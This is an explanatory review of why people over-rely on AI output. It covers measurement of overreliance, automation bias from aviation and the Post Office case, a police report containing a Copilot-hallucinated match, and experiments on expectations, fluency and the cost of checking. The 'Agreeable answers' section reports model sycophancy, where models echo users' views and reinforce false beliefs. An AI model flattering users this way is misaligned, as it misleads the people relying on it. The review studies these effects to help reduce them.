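# Why people rely too much on AI: expectations, verification and speed

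## What overreliance means and how it is measured

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output or action when it is wrong, or giving the system work it should not do. Researchers studied the same behaviour in pilots and ships' crews long before chatbots existed. They now also study doctors who follow a mistaken AI diagnosis, lawyers who file invented citations and programmers who accept insecure code.

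A British case from 2025 is a simple example. On 24 October, West Midlands Police gave Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises the council on safety at sports grounds, a written report on the risks of an upcoming football match in the city between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report incorrectly stated that Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, a match that never took place. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Andy Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reported that one interviewee traced the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for false content that a model presents as fact. The chief constable had told both the inspectors and Parliament that the force used no AI in preparing the report.

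The invented match did not cause the ban on visiting fans, which the group had decided on eight days earlier, but the group's chair intended to use the report to reconsider it. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) went further. The committee had seen confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about earlier disorder in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and it concluded that the force "failed to do even basic due diligence". Neither inquiry established why nobody looked the match up, although checking a list of fixtures would have exposed the error in minutes. Both found confirmation bias (a preference for evidence that fits what one already thinks) in the force's wider assessment. Trust in the assistant, haste and a wish for supporting material could each explain how the invented match got into the report.

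### Reliance is behaviour, trust is an attitude

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance strictly as a behaviour, regardless of what the person feels. Its example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole despite knowing enough to act differently. The paper adds that this behaviour is typically unintentional.

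Underreliance is the opposite error, which means rejecting or not using AI help that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses a stricter definition, in which the person must be able to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. Under this definition, someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system gets good results but is merely complying.

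Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and it may not show in their behaviour. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an influential review of earlier research, describes a chain in which beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and intention leads to use if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, and a worker may distrust a tool but use it because the job requires it. Surveys of whether people trust AI are therefore weak evidence about how often they accept its mistakes.

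Calibration is how closely a person's confidence in a system matches how often the system is right. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also define resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions of the system. These matter because a user can be perfectly calibrated on average without knowing which answers to check, as when they are 80% confident in every answer from a system that is right 80% of the time.

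### What aviation and process control contributed

Lee and See open with examples of people relying too much or too little on automation. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators relied too little on automation, rejecting automated controllers and losing their benefits.

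Parasuraman and Riley named these failures in 1997, and researchers still use their terms. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation, commonly caused by false alarms. When designers set an alarm without considering how rare the danger is, most of its warnings are false, and operators learn to ignore it. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the people who must work alongside it. Operators are left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do, which can lead to misuse or disuse.

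Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgment. The UK Post Office scandal is a well-known example, though the software involved was not AI. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe how a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Officials were more willing to believe that hundreds of these people had stolen money than that the software was faulty.

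Kahn and colleagues separate errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. The police report contained an error of commission. Their example of omission is the first fatal US accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel, was watching a film. Text can also lead to errors of omission. If an AI summary of a contract leaves out the one clause that matters, a reader who takes the summary as complete has accepted a wrong output, even if every sentence in it is true.

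Complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system, usually after it has worked well for some time. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern back to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", the idea that once a machine does the routine work, people supervise it and lose the practice they would need to step in when it fails. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey covered aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the review concluded that complacency and automation bias both result from how people divide their limited attention, and that people are most likely to stop checking independently when they have a lot to think about. On this account, people can make these errors without being gullible or lazy.

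### Counting the errors

In a typical experiment, a participant answers a series of questions with advice from an AI system, and the researchers know which advice is wrong. Each case falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the advice is right or wrong and whether the participant accepts or rejects it. Suppose a system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 78 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones.

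| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI answer right** | 78 (appropriate reliance) | 2 (underreliance) | 80 |
| **AI answer wrong** | 12 (overreliance) | 8 (appropriate reliance) | 20 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The acceptance rate is the share of all answers that the user accepts, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, 12 out of 20, or 60%. The underreliance rate is the share of right answers that the user rejects, 2 out of 80, or 2.5%.

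The acceptance rate alone does not measure overreliance. If a system is right 90 times in 100 and a user accepts exactly those 90 answers, acceptance is 90% and overreliance is zero. If a system is wrong 20 times in 100 and a user accepts all 20 wrong answers along with 70 of the right ones, acceptance is again 90%, but overreliance is 100%. Knowing the system's accuracy narrows the possible range of overreliance but does not give an exact figure. When 20 of 100 answers are wrong and the user accepts 90, the user has accepted between 10 and 20 wrong answers.

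The user in the table has some ability to tell good answers from bad, because they let through fewer errors than someone who accepted 90 answers at random, who would let through about 18 of the 20. If the user supplies the correct answer whenever they reject a wrong one, the user and the AI together finish with 86 right answers, compared with 80 if the user accepted everything. Checking can therefore improve the overall result even when the overreliance rate is high, which is a reason to report the whole table.

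Even the full table counts a person as accepting the AI's error if they had already reached the same wrong answer alone, although the AI did not influence them. For this reason, 20 of Raees and Papangelis's 22 studies used a two-step procedure, in which participants answer first, see the advice and then may revise. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) computes overreliance only over cases where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Suppose the user in the example had independently made 5 of the 12 accepted errors. The user would then have initially disagreed with 15 of the AI's wrong answers and switched to 7 of them, so the rate would fall from 60% to 47%.

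Ten of the 22 studies used some form of a related pair of measures to assess whether advice helps or harms. Relative AI reliance is how often people whose first answer is wrong switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people whose first answer is right keep it despite wrong advice. Eight studies also reported how often participants agreed with the AI, a figure with the same weakness as the acceptance rate. Another reason comparisons across these studies are shaky is that 20 of the 22 tested lay people or online crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise, and 7 used a simulated AI.

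### Why chatbots are harder to measure

All of these measures assume a single piece of advice that is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this assumption doesn't hold for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Users don't accept advice at a single moment in a conversation, and the model may influence how they frame a problem well before it recommends anything. A long answer can have accurate facts but faulty logic, and a user may keep one paragraph and discard the next. When someone asks for advice on a career or a relationship, there is no correct answer to compare the advice with.

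They propose finer measures for such cases: how much of the model's text the user keeps in the final draft, whether the user opens the cited sources, and how users respond to errors that researchers have planted. They also suggest judging reliance by its outcome, so that overreliance would mean relying on the model and failing to achieve one's goal. This makes overreliance measurable in open-ended uses, but it mixes the user's judgment with luck, because the outcome doesn't always match the quality of the advice.

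How common overreliance is outside the laboratory remains uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models classify 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and counted an incident as overreliance only when all three agreed. The yearly number of overreliance incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all incidents. But the database omits errors that nobody noticed and occasions when people checked properly. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence is thin, which they attribute partly to a lack of good measures.

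### Three explanations and one company's framework

Explanations of why people accept wrong outputs focus on users' beliefs, their tools and the pace of the work. Users assume that an advanced system knows better than they do, and defer to it. Interfaces built for efficiency deliver answers quickly, but checking whether those answers are correct still takes a lot of time, effort and skill, so skipping the check can seem worth the risk. Autonomous systems act faster than people can review their actions. There are other ways to group the causes. Kahn and colleagues, for instance, have a separate category for organisations, whose training and rules can make deferring to a machine part of the job.

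Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a guide for teams that build AI products, covers similar ground from the designer's side. It grew out of research that includes a review of about 60 papers by Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, who observed that calls for human oversight make users the last line of defence against AI failures. The framework sets product teams three goals:

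- give users a realistic mental model of what the system can do and what mistakes it makes;
- signal to users when they should verify;
- make verification easier.

The first goal is about expectations, and the other two are about checking. Microsoft says in its definition that people accept wrong outputs "typically because AI system design makes it difficult to spot errors". One suggested remedy is cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by having them decide for themselves first. Microsoft warns that remedies can backfire, because explanations can raise trust even when they are incorrect, and the mere presence of sources can make an answer more believable.

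Speed has no goal of its own, but a note says that the risk is higher where AI can act without giving the user a chance to review. Many AI agents can do this, because they use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without instructions for each one. A coding agent, for example, can plan a change, edit the files, run the tests and try again until they pass. Many agents show an approval prompt, which asks for a person's permission before an action such as deleting a file. Users can often switch to auto-approve, which lets the agent proceed without asking. Where the prompts stay on, their value depends on review capacity, the amount of AI work that the available people can check properly in a given time. People who face a long run of prompts may stop reading them. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers also take shortcuts, treating an agent's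 plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

Like an acceptance rate, a log of approvals is poor evidence that anyone checked the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific work, points out that when the record holds only "accept" or "reject", nobody can later tell whether a result was examined or approved without checking. Planting errors is one way to test whether people check. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people Python programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes code that passed its checks despite a hidden defect. Participants readily spotted the faults that caused a visible failure. They often missed the hidden defects, and when they did, they were often highly confident in the code.

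## The view that users expect too much of capable systems

Many researchers trace overreliance to a mistaken belief about what a system can do. Lee and See's work on calibration treats misuse as a result of overtrust. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, defines overreliance as accepting wrong output when people overestimate the system or underestimate themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues see agreement across disciplines that overreliance arises from a mismatch between the user's trust or expectations and the system.

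On this view, a person can decide sensibly and still rely too much on AI. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give a rule for when to use a model's answer. Suppose using a right answer is worth 1 point and avoiding a wrong one is worth α points. If the user thinks the answer is right with probability *b*, using it has an expected value of *b*, and not using it has an expected value of α(1 − *b*). The user should therefore use the answer when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). If avoiding a wrong answer is worth nine times as much as using a right one, the user should be at least 90% confident in the answer before using it.

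Someone who applies the 90% threshold to tax questions and believes that a chatbot gets 95% of them right will use its answers. If the chatbot actually gets 70% right, they will make many mistakes because their belief is wrong, even though the rule is sound and they followed it. This view can be tested by changing what people believe about a system while keeping the system and the work of checking it the same. If the view is right, how much people rely on the system should change.

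### Deference to the machine

People may assume that a machine is more accurate and consistent than a person because it is a machine. Marketing can strengthen this assumption. In *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024), Nyalleng Moorosi of the Distributed AI Research Institute says that AI is seen as so advanced that "people are afraid to question it". Moorosi thinks people who disagree with such a system come to doubt themselves.

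The cleanest experiments keep the system constant and vary only its description. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human–Computer Interaction* (2022), Thomas Kosch and colleagues gave participants word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an adaptive AI was helping. These participants expected to do better, and they kept that expectation after working on the puzzles. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people that a mental health chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. People who expected a caring chatbot rated the same system as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective than others did.

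A more recent experiment used messages modelled on media coverage of language models. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that the companion framing changed participants' answers to a survey about 40 mental capacities the models might have.

All three experiments support the first half of the argument, that a description alone can change what people expect. They don't establish the second half, because none of them counted how often people accepted wrong answers. Spichak describes an experiment that did measure the effect of wrong advice. In it, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions from an AI assistant, which the researchers had set up to be wrong on some scans. On those scans, accuracy fell from around 80% to about 22% among radiologists with little or moderate experience, and from nearly 80% to 45%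 among the most experienced. However, the article describes no comparison with the same wrong suggestions from a human colleague, so the radiologists may have been deferring to a second opinion, whatever its source.

There is also evidence, at least in medicine, that an AI label can make people trust an answer less. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) found that people trusted accurate AI-written medical answers more when they believed a doctor had given them. Medical experts also rated AI-written answers higher when they didn't know the source. The paper's finding that people trusted inaccurate answers therefore needs an explanation other than high expectations of AI.

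### From hard tasks to easy ones

A person's success at a hard task is good evidence that they can do an easier one. Someone who can do multivariable calculus, for example, can almost certainly add. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how people reason similarly about AI, taking its fluent style and its performance across many tasks as evidence of human-like understanding. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that a system able to attempt almost anything can create an "illusion of universal competence".

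Vafa and colleagues studied the inference directly. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions prompted no revision, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that prompted revisions.

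They then trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their expectations. Its predictions suggest that people rank questions by how hard they are for humans. Seeing a model answer a basic question about colour did little to change expectations about a complex chemistry question, but seeing it fail the basic question made people more likely to revise those expectations. This would be reasonable if the model were a person. But Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked the players in one football puzzle but failed on a nearly identical one. In both cases, people who saw the right answer had become more confident that the model would get the other question right.

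A more capable model can therefore give its users worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may give it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, the model gets a third of the questions wrong. The user trusts the weaker model only with arithmetic, so it gets none wrong.

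To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared the performance of eight models with the beliefs people would probably form about them, scoring the match from 0 to 1. For a user who needs to be 50% confident before using an answer, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. For a user who needs to be 99% confident, it scored worst, at 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca 7B scored 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The gap at the high threshold is small, though, and the beliefs came from the predictive model rather than from people deciding whether to use GPT-4.

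The best-known workplace evidence is a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with access to it worked faster and produced better results than those without. On another task, which the researchers had designed to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct solution. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) explains that the "jagged technological frontier" refers to GPT-4 doing well on some tasks and badly on others that seemed similar. The same paper cites evidence that people are good at predicting how another person will do on one task from how they did on another, but poor at predicting this for a language model.

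The consultants' results fit the view that users expect too much of capable systems, but don't prove it. The main comparison measures what the consultants produced, not what they thought GPT-4 could do. A consultant who suspected an error but did not want to redo the analysis would have contributed to the same result.

These experiments used models that are now several generations old, so the particular failures are a poor guide to current systems. But the tasks that are hard for people are still not always the ones that are hard for models. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), language models scored 100% on addition and between 90% and 98% on three other tasks that economists use to make experimental participants exert effort. The models did worse at counting zeros because it required searching an image, although economists consider this task less demanding than addition for people.

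### Fluency, length and polish

Users who can't easily judge an answer's content may judge its presentation instead. Passi and colleagues report that people often treat the fluency, length and speed of AI output as signs of accuracy. This shortcut has some value with human authors, since a clear and detailed explanation usually takes knowledge and effort to write, but a language model can produce one as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

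*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how far people misjudge the accuracy of a model's answers. The researchers used the probability a model assigns to each possible answer, which users don't normally see, as the model's confidence. They showed 301 people questions with a model's explanation of its answer, and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was right. With the models' default explanations, people tended to overestimate accuracy, which Steyvers described to UC Irvine (2025) as "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know." Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

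Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between a model's confidence and users' confidence in it the calibration gap. They narrowed the gap by rewording explanations to match the model's confidence, which suggests that the original wording contributed to it. The amount of overestimation is harder to generalise, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure in order to study the full range of model confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% correctly, so a person whose expectations came from easier everyday questions would look overconfident on this set.

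The medical study by Shekar and colleagues, later published in *NEJM AI*, also found that people struggled to look beyond how an answer was presented. The researchers took 150 questions from an online health service, generated an AI answer to each, and had four physicians judge the AI answers. They classed 44% as low in accuracy. In experiments with 300 people in total, participants did about as well as chance at guessing whether an answer came from a doctor or an AI. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they were inclined to follow the advice.

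The doctors' and AI answers did not differ significantly in word count, emotional tone or a standard measure of readability, so length can't explain this result. But participants found the AI answers easier to understand, rating them about 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the doctors' answers, some of which contained typing errors and clipped sentences. Clear writing may have made the AI answers seem better supported than they were. The "low accuracy" group included answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate, so its answers were not all plainly false.

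Many newer systems also show users some of the reasoning behind an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether this helps people who can't solve the problem themselves. They recruited high school graduates, 25 for each of five versions of the experiment, and gave them science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. Each person judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

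| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and argument in its favour | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The right-hand column shows the overreliance rate. The figures only weakly support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Showing the full reasoning helped on balance, because it raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, or about four judgments in a group this size.

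Stronger evidence of persuasion comes from comparing judgments by whether participants found the full reasoning helpful. When they did, they judged 87% of the answers correct, but only 56% of these judgments were right. When they didn't, they judged 36% of the answers correct and were right 67% of the time. Participants seem to have been less cautious when the reasoning made sense to them.

Evidence from everyday use is less direct. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its model Claude from one week in January. In about 12% of them, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users gave more direction in these conversations than in the others; for example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to provide examples. But they were also 5.2 points less likely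 to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

One explanation is that people treat work as finished when it looks finished. Anthropic also suggests that factual precision may matter less in these tasks, such as designing a web page, and that users may test the product outside the conversation, for example by running the code. The differences are small, and the data can't show what caused them.

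Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked at a larger set of real conversations with several chatbots. Users visibly questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Almost 32% of all such answers referred to research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% included a web address.

Biswas and Lin found that users tended to question and object more when chatbots appealed to authority. If such appeals simply reassured people, users should question them less. This doesn't show that the appeals provoked scrutiny, because chatbots may use them more on disputed subjects. The 28.7% figure is also an uncertain measure of how often users check answers in general. It leaves out answers to which the user never replied, and users who looked something up elsewhere may count as having accepted the answer.

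### Agreeable answers

Language models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Passi and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of models' answers to philosophical questions matched the views users had described when introducing themselves. A user who sees the model as an independent source may treat this agreement as confirmation, when the model has only repeated the user's opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which agreement strengthens existing beliefs and discourages critical evaluation.

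In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophancy affects trust. Participants talked to AI models about personal conflicts, and those who received sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were in the right. They also trusted the model more, rated its responses more highly and were more willing to use it again.

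People don't always respond well to an agreeable model, though. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that the more competent people thought a model was, the more they trusted it and the more useful they found it. A model that was very friendly but not competent seemed less human and frustrated people more. Flattery may therefore increase trust mainly when the system already seems capable.

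This mechanism is also harder to connect to overreliance than the others. If a model endorses a false belief that the user already holds, measures that exclude cases where the user and model agreed from the start would not count it as overreliance. The harm is that the user becomes more confident and less likely to discover the mistake.

### Shaw and Nave on cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, combine several of these ideas. Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, the artificial reasoning that people consult outside their own heads. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about it. In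 their view, surrender happens because people treat fluent, confident output as authoritative and so see less need to examine it.

The experiments used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification.

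The first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 121 worked without AI. Those with the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The table shows how this affected their results on all questions, whether or not they consulted it.

| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
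| Assistant set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
| Assistant set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

The 79.8% figure overstates the assistant's influence. The assistant's wrong answers were always the tempting ones, and many participants would have chosen them anyway, given that people without AI got more than half of the questions wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the damage. Across all the experiments, Shaw and Nave classified 73.2% of the cases in which people consulted a faulty assistant as "surrender", because the person gave its wrong answer. But that answer doesn't show what the person was thinking, since someone who read the justification carefully and found it convincing would have given the same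 one.

The link with trust is the most relevant result for the belief explanation. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a scale of trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer they had asked for, and the later experiments showed the same pattern. The explanation predicts this, but participants filled in the trust scale after answering the questions, so relying on the assistant may have led them to report more trust. Because the researchers did not vary trust themselves, some other trait could also explain both the trust and the reliance.

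In the second experiment, with 485 participants, a 30-second limit on each question lowered accuracy but made little difference to how often people followed the wrong answers they consulted (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). The third experiment, with 450 participants, partly tested whether incentives and feedback would make people more careful. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the other group.

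Shaw and Nave gave the same group both money and feedback, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The feedback could have corrected people's beliefs by showing them that the assistant made mistakes, or the money could have made them try harder without changing their beliefs. Effort probably played some part, because the paid group also did much better on a question without AI, with 64.2% correct against 42.4%. Even with money and feedback, people followed more than half of the wrong answers.

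### Distrust after visible errors

An obvious objection is that people often trust algorithms too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Those who had watched the model perform, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. People also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. If users are this unforgiving, it seems odd to blame overreliance on inflated expectations.

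Later work suggests that the reaction depends on what people have seen. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to make numerical estimates and forecasts, then gave them advice. Participants gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Unlike Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, they had not first watched the algorithm make mistakes. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

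The findings of Vafa and colleagues fit this pattern. They estimate that people who see a language model answer one question wrongly revise their expectations about another question with a probability of 0.46, compared with 0.32 after a right answer. Errors therefore change expectations more often than successes do, provided that people notice them. A wrong forecast is easy to notice, but a patient may never discover an error in a fluent medical answer, so high expectations can persist despite many such errors.

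People also start with different levels of trust in AI. In the second experiment by Shaw and Nave, 170 of the 485 participants used the assistant once or not at all. They reported less trust in AI than the others did. Their accuracy was similar whether the assistant was set to give right or wrong answers, so their main risk was missing good advice.

Aversion therefore limits the belief explanation but does not refute it. Lee and See's theory covers distrust as well as overtrust, and the same person can move from one to the other. The theory has more difficulty explaining why a user who has caught a chatbot inventing facts, and knows that it will do so again, still accepts the next answer unchecked. One possible explanation, based on Lee and See's idea of specificity, is that this user has learned that the system makes mistakes, but not which answers are likely to contain them.

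## The view that checking costs more than it seems worth

A user who knows that a chatbot invents facts may still accept its next answer, because checking it would take longer than the answer seems worth. Accepting usually takes at most one click, while checking can mean opening several pages, redoing a calculation or running a program. On this view, users choose to skip checks to save effort, and better tools can change that choice even if users' opinion of AI stays the same.

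In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they would gain, often without noticing. They reject the idea that human bias makes overreliance inevitable. People rarely send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss, because a mistake would have serious consequences. They also overrule a virtual assistant that has misunderstood them, because the mistake is obvious.

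### When a check is worth making

A simple rule describes the choice. A person checks an answer when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance of an error as the person sees it, d is the chance that the check would find the error, L is the loss that finding it would avoid, and c is the cost of checking. Someone who skips the check expects to lose p × L. Someone who checks pays c, and still suffers the loss when the check misses an error, so they expect to lose c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper option when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to the rule. The rule leaves out the risk that a check leads someone to reject a right answer.

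Suppose a user believes that 2% of a tool's answers are wrong. A check takes 3 minutes and finds 70% of errors, and each missed error takes an hour to fix. The user expects a check to save an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × 60 = 0.84 minutes, less than the 3 minutes it takes, and so skips it. If the tool is actually wrong 10% of the time, a check saves an average of 4.2 minutes, and the user should make it.

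This user's mistake comes from a false belief about the tool, but changing the cost of the check also changes the decision.

| Time a check takes | User who believes 2% of answers are wrong | User who believes 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Checks | Checks |
| 3 minutes | Skips | Checks |
| 5 minutes | Skips | Skips |

Even an overconfident user will make a check that takes only 30 seconds, while a user who knows the true error rate will skip one that takes 5 minutes. Designers can therefore get people to check more by making checks faster, without correcting their beliefs about the error rate. Correcting those beliefs doesn't guarantee that people will check.

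### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot tests were right about as often. Mazes need no expertise, and the researchers could make them harder by making them bigger. To keep trust from affecting the results, they didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was and gave no feedback after practice.

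The first study, with 340 people, used easy mazes (10 by 10 squares), medium ones (25 by 25) and hard ones (50 by 50). Half the participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, and the other half also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. Among people who saw only the exit, overreliance was higher in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. It reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where following a highlighted route saves much more work than in small ones.

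The second study varied how hard the explanation was to use. A further 170 people got the route as written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a highlighted line. The directions contained the same information but took more effort to follow, and overreliance was higher than with highlighting in both medium and hard mazes. It was no lower than with no explanation.

In the third study, the researchers tried to make the AI's errors as obvious as possible in hard mazes. One version stopped the route at the wall it should not have crossed, and another turned the rest of the route blue. Nobody in the blue-route group accepted a wrong answer, but the group had only 15 people.

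The fourth study paid each of 114 participants 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Overreliance was lower at the higher rate. This is the clearest evidence for the cost-benefit account, because the AI, the mazes and the work of checking stayed the same. Unlike Shaw and Nave's experiment, this study changed the payment without adding feedback.

The last study measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. In each round, 76 people chose whether to earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the suggested exit, or fewer credits for solving it with the route as well, and the second offer changed after each choice. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

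These results make it hard to argue that people accept wrong answers regardless of effort or reward. It is less certain how large the effects would be at work. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, and the explanations in these studies always exposed the error, whereas a chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer may hide it. Besides making checking easier, the blue route pointed out the error, so participants hardly had to decide whether to look for one.

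### Explanations that let people verify

Researchers had long hoped that explanations would help people catch an AI's mistakes, but the results of most experiments were disappointing. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. They think it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer.

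They compare two explanations that both highlight text. In one, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace. The user can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. In the other, an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The user can only find this out by reading the whole review, which the AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

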